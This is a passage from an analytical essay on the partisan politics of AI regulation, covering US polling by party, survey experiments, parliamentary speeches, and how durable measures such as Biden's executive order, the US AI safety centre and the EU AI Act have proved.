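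The disagreement did not have to be partisan, since a government of either party might object to a contractor setting conditions on military work, and people in both parties worry about surveillance. But Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that opposed one of Trump's main aims, overriding state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. After that, Trump's supporters could see each new quarrel as part of a campaign against him, and his opponents could see it as the administration punishing a critic.

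Saunders interprets the dispute in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, Saunders describes the government's blacklisting of a leading American AI company as a break with the pro-AI policy that Republican donors expected. In another, Saunders treats the dispute as evidence that the investors' faction rejects Anthropic's whole approach to safety. The second interpretation fits better with Sacks's complaints, though some investors may still dislike the precedent.

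Democrats have not fully embraced Anthropic either. Saunders says that their progressive wing distrusts all large AI companies, and that Hawley, a Republican, would gladly regulate Anthropic along with Meta and Google. Saunders thinks the company appeared at the Vatican with Pope Leo XIV for the release of the pope's first encyclical partly because no American faction backed it. Anthropic therefore looks partisan mainly because a Republican president has fought it.

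That may be enough to affect how people respond to its warnings. Within days of Coxon quitting, Sacks's allies were discussing his contacts. A Republican senator who agrees with Anthropic about testing frontier models now has a reason to keep some distance from the company, much as feminists who opposed cloning kept their distance from the religious right.

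## What voters think about AI, by party

Polls from 2026 show that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans worried about AI and wanted the government to keep it under control. Democrats were more supportive of regulation. The two parties' voters were about equally worried in the spring, but by late September, after President Trump had dismissed the danger, Democrats seemed much more worried than Republicans.

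### Worry, regulation and China

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 about the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The parties were closer on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China, and less about the environment.

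In a Politico poll from the same month, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce that risk and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. At least some respondents must have thought that AI could destroy humanity and still opposed slowing down. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because they may have thought the chance was small, or that China would build the same systems anyway.

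Several other polls let us compare the parties question by question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February and March and the other in June and July. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey on AI's risks, conducted from September 18 to 21. In mid-May, Fox News (2026) polled voters on regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page set of results, with no sponsor listed, from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16.

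| Subject | Answer | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | AI is advancing too quickly | May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| Worry | AI's effect on the country will be negative | June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Worry | I could lose my job or hours to AI | February–March | 35% | 21% | 14 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
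| Worry | AI's risks are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| Worry | AI is developing too fast | September | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Regulation | Safety should come before innovation | September | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Regulation | I oppose new data centres in my area | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
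| Regulation | The government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Other countries | The US should coordinate AI regulation with them | May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | Fox News |

On regulation, the gap was small when pollsters asked about a goal, such as safety, and larger when they asked whether the government had done enough. Most Republicans wanted more regulation, but a Republican could put safety first and still doubt that the government should provide it. Republicans and Democrats had split similarly over GM food, agreeing about how safe it was but not about mandatory labels. If the September figures are right, AI no longer fits that pattern, because the parties had also come to disagree about the danger.

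The wording of a question matters most when the question concerns China. Balara (2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed AI's risks, and only two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option included a benefit but no drawback. Politico's question included a drawback, the possibility of falling behind, and the large majority for caution disappeared. Politico's version is closer to the choice Trump gave voters when he rejected a slowdown, so it is probably the better guide to how a real campaign over a pause would go.

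The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults what effect AI would have on American competition with China. Only 5% expected a positive effect, 43% a negative one, and 30% were unsure, with little difference between the parties. Some respondents may have meant that AI would intensify the rivalry, rather than that the United States would lose. Still, few Republicans seemed to share Trump's confidence that AI would put the country ahead.

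In the same survey, 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, and 15% wanted the states to. Among Republicans, the split was 47% to 15%. Republican governors who defended state AI laws therefore had less public support for state-led regulation than their success in 2025 might suggest. But a third of adults had no opinion, and people who want the federal government to lead may not want it to block state laws before it has passed any of its own.

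### Has the party gap grown?

The longest series of surveys comes from the Pew Research Center. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in its earlier surveys, but Democrats had become just as worried by late 2025, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

Pew also asks people how much confidence they have in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Republicans used to have less confidence than Democrats, but in February 2026 Democrats had less. The change of president is the obvious explanation. People tend to trust regulators more when their own party appoints them, so the gap could reverse again in 2029 even if nobody's views on AI change.

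The two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys cover only four months, but 1,241 people answered both.

| Answer | Democrats, February–March | Republicans, February–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 80% | 58% |
| I oppose new data centres in my area | 57% | 39% | 69% | 54% |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 38% | 41% | 36% |

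Each gap narrowed by two or three points, too little to be meaningful in samples of this size. Opposition to local data centres rose much more, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. This similar rise in both parties came months before November's local votes.

In September, employees of AI companies warned of human extinction and Trump called the idea a hoax. Comparing YouGov's poll from the end of May with the AP-NORC poll suggests that the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 66% to about half, while the Democratic share rose slightly. Overall opinion had hardly changed since the start of the year. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the AP-NORC figure was 64%. A widening party gap with stable overall opinion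 is consistent with partisan sorting.

These polls are hard to compare because they come from three different pollsters, who recruit people and word the question differently. Undecided people can't explain the Republican drop, since 94% of Republicans had told YouGov that AI was advancing either too quickly or at about the right pace. But a difference in who answered could explain much of it. YouGov's own September poll found a 24-point gap on how serious the risks were, which is consistent with AP-NORC's result, although YouGov had asked a different question in May. The evidence for a new divide is suggestive, and a pollster could quickly confirm or refute it by repeating one of the spring questions.

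Many Republicans had not yet learned Trump's position in mid-September. In the *Trump and AI* poll, which began two days after he rejected a slowdown, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. 42% said he put innovation first, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. Republican opinion could therefore still change considerably as more voters learned his position.

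One other series, Gallup's regular survey of American workers, shows a partisan gap appearing. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used the survey to compare how likely Democrats and Republicans thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. It found no significant difference through 2025, but a small gap of 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026, well before the alarm of September.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

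Polls seem to disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a survey of 1,074 likely voters in mid-September, gave Democrats a "significant advantage". Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, had them ahead by 13 points. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in a New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, and their two-point lead was within the margin of error. Fox News (2026) had found a small Democratic lead in April, also within the margin of error. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better.

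| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | Hardly any |
| New York Times/Siena, September, in Rothschild | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September, in Ortutay and Sanders | About 20% | About 20% | About 40% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |

The polls conflict largely because they offered different answers. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and nearly six in ten chose one of those options. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, and 13% did. Someone who distrusts both parties but dislikes the Democrats slightly less would count as a Democratic supporter in Quinnipiac's poll and as trusting neither party in AP-NORC's. The polls also covered different groups, with Quinnipiac surveying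 registered voters, Rasmussen likely voters and AP-NORC all adults.

Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll may also have had little to do with AI. Voters in the same poll preferred Democrats for control of the House by 12 points, 51% to 39%, so respondents may have just named the party they already planned to vote for. Democrats led on all seven issues in the poll, including immigration.

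None of this explains why the New York Times/Siena poll had Republicans slightly ahead, 42% to 40%, while Democrats led on everything else. That poll came out on September 15, before most voters could have heard much about Trump's rejection of a slowdown, so the later polls may reflect a real shift towards Democrats. The difference could also be due to chance, since with a gap that small in a sample of ordinary size, either party might have been a few points ahead.

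The AP-NORC format is the most informative about issue ownership because it lets people answer "neither" or "both", and a party that owned the issue would not lose most people to those answers. Only about half of each party's own supporters said their party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll from February and March had also found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. The forced choice is a better guide to an election, where voters choose mainly between the two parties.

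Opinions about AI differed widely by age. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Some of that gap exists on every issue because young voters lean Democratic. But the under-30s were also more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, and 70% of them opposed local data centres in the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the highest share of any age group.

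### How an advocacy group's poll can inflate agreement

Groups that want AI regulation publish some of the highest figures for public agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that 80% of likely voters preferred the institute's vision for AI and 10% preferred the alternative. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *New Polling* found 81% support for "guardrails" and 6% support for no regulation in states with competitive Senate races.

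A poll can combine several popular ideas in a single answer. The Future of Life Institute's first statement described AI that serves people and doesn't replace them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and companies that pay for the harm they cause. The second described fast progress, few heavy rules and reliance on engineering and markets. A voter who cared only about children's safety had to choose the first statement, and so also endorsed limits on concentrated power. The second statement did not promise cures, cheaper goods or a lead over China, the benefits that supporters of fast development usually cite.

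A second method is to offer an alternative that almost nobody wants. Most critics of AI regulation accept some rules, so a choice between guardrails and no regulation gives them no option that fits their view. Rasmussen also offered two options, but its second was for the government to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. This wording made the case against regulation sound more reasonable, and 26% chose that option, while 64% chose regulation.

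Pollsters can also ask whether people agree with a principle without mentioning any objections to it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and 9% disagreed. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially on a subject they have rarely thought about. The result is weak evidence of how many would still agree after hearing that a prohibition might delay medical research or require a treaty with China.

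The groups' summaries can also hide party differences. The institute called its results a bipartisan consensus, but 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters chose its vision, compared with 73% of Trump's. That 16-point gap is wider than several in the independent polls.

These polls are probably right about the direction of opinion but wrong about its strength. Independent pollsters also find majorities for regulation in both parties. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which covers surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, reports that large majorities of Democrats and Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. This is stronger evidence than support for "guardrails", because Republicans usually dislike proposals for new agencies. Independent polls can also be poorly worded, as Fox's question about careful development shows.

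### What political messages do

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment to find out what happens when politicians start talking about AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Most were pessimistic about AI and knew little about it. Two-thirds expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by making predictions.

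The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised to do both. Everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

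| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Chose the balanced petition, among those willing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | About 36% |
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points | Up 3.9 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points | Up 6.1 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change | No significant change |

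The messages changed what people wanted from politicians, but none made people more willing to sign a petition. Among those who were willing to sign, two of the three messages shifted support towards the balanced petition and away from the others, which is what Battiston and colleagues mean when they say that politicizing AI reduced polarization. They suggest that parties have been slow to campaign on AI because doing so would calm their supporters rather than mobilize them.

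The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad for these results. The pessimistic message, which is the one a critic of AI companies would use, produced the largest rise in demand for intervention without making people less willing to sign a petition. The findings on mobilization also rely on what people said they would do. Only around 3% of the sample signed a petition, and the researchers could not connect those signatures to the statements people had read. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

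Some groups also differed from the average. Statements about AI made opinion more polarized among people over 65, people who disliked technology, people who were neither working nor studying, and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. If AI begins to replace many workers, the last two groups will grow.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study in Public Opinion Quarterly by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues, found that people's beliefs about the effects of AI lined up with their existing politics. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the researchers asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used a statistical method to sort respondents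 with similar answers into four groups, from strong supporters of AI to people who saw it as a threat. Those who felt threatened wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while the optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for example through retraining. The researchers concluded that a politician could easily exploit this division.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Borwein and colleagues measured what people already believed and how those beliefs related to their politics, while Battiston and colleagues measured how a message changed people's views. Battiston and colleagues use "polarization" to mean the popularity of the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not the distance between parties. Both studies could be right if voters already lean in different directions but respond moderately to a politician they have never heard of.

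The fictitious politician in the experiment belonged to no party. Left-wing and right-wing respondents reacted to the statements in much the same way, and people often moved away from their earlier opinions. For instance, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. Messages in real campaigns rarely come without a party label, which can change how voters respond. When Merkley and Stecula attributed statements on climate change to Democrats, Republicans became more sceptical. An experiment that put Trump's name on the optimistic message and a leading Democrat's on the pessimistic one might well divide voters by party.

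The fieldwork also ended the day before the 2024 presidential election, when party platforms and politicians' social media posts hardly mentioned AI. American voters have since heard Trump champion AI companies and Senate Democrats promise to make AI safety a priority. The statements were about jobs and wages, not the possibility that AI could escape human control. The experiment is therefore good evidence about an issue without party cues, but AI now has such cues in the United States.

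Borwein and colleagues' prediction also has a weakness, because it rests on a single survey, which can show that beliefs match party loyalties but not that the match is getting closer. In earlier work that Battiston and colleagues cite, members of the same team found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Even if voters are divided over AI, politicians may find that division harder to exploit than divisions over immigration or trade.

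### Who uses AI at work

If Republicans and Democrats used AI very differently, their experiences could lead them to different opinions of it. At first sight, their use does differ. Bloom and Makridis found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, and that Democrats used it for a wider range of tasks.

But Democrats are more likely to have degrees and to work in jobs where AI is useful, for employers who encourage it. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education, the gap in AI use between the parties was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats. Workers don't seem to be adopting or refusing AI to express a political identity.

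Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally when a survey counts every use, at work or elsewhere. In the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, and about a third of each had used it many times or almost daily. Democrats were more critical of AI even though they used it about as much. Among people who had not used AI, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

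### Voters and parliaments in other countries

Opinion in other countries suggests that AI regulation need not divide left from right. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, made either governments or companies responsible, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying these features separately let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

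People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, an effect roughly four times as large as either of the other two. The preference for safety was particularly strong in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Voters in Fox's May poll were similarly divided, splitting 51% to 49% on coordinating with other countries.

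Left-right ideology made no clear difference to which proposals people chose, or to whether they wanted regulation at all. Their answers depended on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them personally. This doesn't rule out a party gap in the United States, because Americans were only a seventh of the sample and "left" and "right" mean different things in different countries. But it suggests that the 22-point American gap on whether the government has done enough comes from American politics rather than from anything about AI that appeals more to one side.

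Richer, more educated respondents in managerial and professional jobs put less weight on safety than other respondents did. Politicians mostly come from that group, which may be one reason governments have been slower to restrict AI than voters say they would like.

Politicians are already more divided by party than these voters are. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to classify what each said, and they checked samples by hand. These speeches had become more common by 2026 but were still less than 1% of the total.

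About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers. Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic politicians described it as an opportunity in 80% or more of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, and greens leaned towards threat. In response, the radical left mostly proposed restrictions, while the right mostly proposed investment. Compensation for people who lose their jobs made up only 2.3% of the responses that speakers proposed.

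The radical right sided with the mainstream right, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. This makes Steve Bannon's wing of the Republican Party look unusual. In most of these countries, left-wing critics of AI seem to have no large right-wing group in parliament to ally with, at least on jobs. The study did not cover speeches about children or loss of human control, which might show a different pattern.

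Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, after accounting for ideology, country and year. Some of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in 2026 may therefore be because a Republican was president, and a Democratic successor might sound more like Trump on AI.

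## Whether AI rules can survive a change of government

Any AI safety rule that Congress or a president adopts in the next few years will eventually come under the control of people who opposed it. This has already happened to President Joe Biden's main policy on AI, which lasted less than 15 months. The European Union's AI Act has survived an election, but legislators have since delayed large parts of it.

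A rule is durable if it is still in force, funded and enforced after its opponents take power. It can meet one condition and fail the others, as when a law remains in force but the agency responsible for it has hardly any staff. *Conceptualising reform endurance* (2023), a chapter in a book about lasting reforms, argues that endurance involves change as well as stability. This matters for AI because a safety rule written for one year's models may miss the dangers of the next year's.

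### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened after the passage of six American reforms meant to benefit the general public. Kelman (2008) explained in *How to sustain reforms* that such reforms are among the hardest to achieve, because no powerful group wants them and some may oppose them.

In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said that policies last longer when they create their own support. People who benefit from a policy organize to defend it. Companies and consumers make investments that are hard to reverse and pay off only if the policy continues. Opponents weaken or start to disagree among themselves. A later government may then find repeal too difficult even if it dislikes the policy.

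Patashnik cited research showing that a federal programme has a 4–5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years. If that risk is constant, between a third and two-fifths of programmes are altered or ended within a decade. The risk is much lower for programmes that get through the decade. He also cited a finding that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to be repealed than laws with votes from both, even if the total number of votes is the same.

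Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite a study showing that laws passed when one party controls the presidency and Congress are more likely to persist in their original form. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a party with full control can still win votes from the other side. It may also write a more coherent law if it needs fewer concessions. Patashnik and Zelizer add that a reform can unravel without a change of party. George H. W. Bush was vice president when the 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but as president he pushed for new ones.

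*How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff 2023) compared more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in referendums since 1900. Chance plays a large part in votes that close, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Results were similar for a smaller set of bills in Congress, although those that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

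Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support, which counts against Patashnik's account. The policies seemed to last because people stopped thinking about them after the vote. Policies that affected more people or had received more news coverage were less persistent.

AI safety rules look vulnerable on either account. Patashnik warns about policies whose benefits are spread thinly while their costs fall heavily on a few. The main benefit of an AI safety rule is a disaster that doesn't happen, which nobody can point to, and a few rich companies bear most of the cost. The public is also unlikely to stop thinking about AI. Current polls show large majorities for regulation, but Patashnik considers public opinion at the time a law passes a poor guide to whether it will last.

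### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. It also set rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Congress had passed no law on these subjects, so Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national security.

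The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need anyone's consent, and neither had Obama when he ended Bush's limits on stem cell funding. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the companies' reports routine, but never finished it. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) counted the repeal among the industry's gains under Trump and predicted that a public backlash could reverse them. No organized group had lost enough from the repeal to fight it, and companies had spent little on complying.

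The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created to test advanced models, has lasted longer. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued voluntary testing, but put more emphasis on national security and on helping American companies compete.

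In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of CAISI's parent institute would fill in.

On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The "pro-human" coalition wants to prohibit superintelligence, and its demand could become harder to explain if the government uses that name for all AI.

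The centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or suppress its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

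In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the centre by law, under a fourth name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee its funding, because Congress decides each year how much of an authorized sum to provide.

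### Delays to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act had a stronger start than Biden's order. It is a statute, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. It took effect that August, with its provisions due to apply in stages. Elections in June 2024 had moved the Parliament to the right, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delays. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reported that the Commission wanted to streamline existing laws, cut compliance costs and encourage innovation.

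Parliament and the national governments agreed on amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The "high-risk" rules in the table cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, lending and policing.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | In force, with a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
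| Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | In force and enforceable |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explained that the delay gives a committee time to write the technical standards that companies will follow. That is reasonable, because companies can hardly comply with requirements that nobody has specified. But the amendments took effect six days before the stand-alone high-risk rules were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by doing so and may wait next time. This weakens one of Patashnik's main sources of durability, which is investment by companies that expect a rule to continue.

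The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause, and not all of them favoured the industry. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) noted that they also gave a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the law. The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, kept their schedule. One likely reason is that they apply to a few mostly American developers, while the high-risk rules affect ordinary businesses throughout Europe.

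Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March only eight member countries had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact for enforcement, a step due the previous August.

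The AI Office has started to use its powers. Its first formal questions to developers came on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed, Uuk (2026) reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also described an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signers complained that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

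The EU changed its high-risk AI rules before they applied, as Colorado did with its law on AI discrimination. Long preparation periods help companies adjust, but they also give opponents time to act before anyone has benefited. Patashnik made a similar point about the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, whose main benefits arrived years after some of its visible costs.

### Orders, agencies, laws and promises

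American presidents have also relied on companies' promises. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists 15 companies that promised Biden's White House to test models before release, protect them from theft, label AI content and share information about risks. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), a June 2026 order under Trump led to a framework that lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

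At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its main elements as independent audits and internal controls. All but xAI had also made the promises to Biden, so the practice of promising to test models has outlasted a change of government that ended Biden's order. But the commitments are voluntary, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported, and by November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

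| Form of rule | Who can end or weaken it | Record on AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The next president, alone and immediately | Biden's order lasted less than 15 months |
| Agency without its own law | The president and the department in charge, by changing its mission, leaders or budget | The US institute survives, but is small and has stopped publishing |
| Statute | A later legislature or a court, or a government that does not enforce it | The EU delayed part of its law, and Colorado replaced its law before it applied |
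| Voluntary commitment | Each company, at any time | Several companies made new promises to Trump after making similar ones to Biden |

California's and New York's laws on frontier models have survived a hostile president, but neither state has yet elected a governor or legislature hostile to them. Trump's successor can revoke his order against state AI laws, just as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

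### Should AI safety stay out of party politics?

People who want AI safety rules disagree about whether they should insist on support from both parties.

Those who favour neutrality usually cite climate change. Republican voters and politicians came to see climate policy as a Democratic cause, and federal policy then depended on who had won the last election. The same pattern could do more harm with AI, because companies keep training new models, and four years without rules might include the years when rules are most needed.

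The best historical example for supporters of bipartisan AI rules is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Senate voted 83–0 to ratify it in 1988, and the United States has stayed in under presidents of both parties. Bipartisan support did not keep the rules weak. The original treaty aimed only to halve production of the main chemicals, but governments later agreed to end it almost completely. It helped that the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, whereas AI companies have no equally profitable substitute for more capable models.

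The opposing view is that the parties agree mostly on rules that demand little. At its meeting in June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee approved the bill on the AI testing centre, along with bills for voluntary guidelines on federal data, voluntary resources for documenting AI models and a voluntary programme to track AI flaws. It put off the argument about the centre's budget. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centres if she even proposed studying their effects on nearby communities.

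On this view, large reforms pass when one party adopts a cause and wins an election. Patashnik and Zelizer write that the Democratic landslide of 1964 made it "virtually inevitable" that Congress would pass Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 with no Republican votes. Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

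These examples are less reassuring for AI safety than they first appear. Medicare was a Democratic cause, but about half of House Republicans voted for it in the end. Both programmes also gave millions of people a benefit they could see. Even so, the Affordable Care Act lost its penalty for going without insurance and several cost controls, including the parts that economists thought most important. An AI safety law might similarly keep its popular protections for children and lose its audits of frontier models.

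The history of climate policy gives some support to each side. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, so party capture can't be the only reason that climate policy stalled. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without any Republican votes, after decades of seeking agreement between the parties had not produced a law that large. In 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early without any Democratic votes. Some House Republicans had asked to keep credits that were paying for factories in their districts, and the credits for manufacturing fared better than those for electric cars. Corporate investment gave the law some protection, as Patashnik's theory predicts, but did not save all of it.

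Democrats can't pass federal AI rules alone while Trump can veto their bills. They could campaign on AI safety and hope to legislate after the 2028 election, but they would probably still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and that is a long wait when the technology is moving so fast. A single party can pass state laws immediately, and those laws can give Congress a reason to negotiate, as Vermont's labelling law did. The most promising strategy is therefore probably to seek votes from both parties in Congress while passing laws in whichever states are willing.

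### Building rules to last

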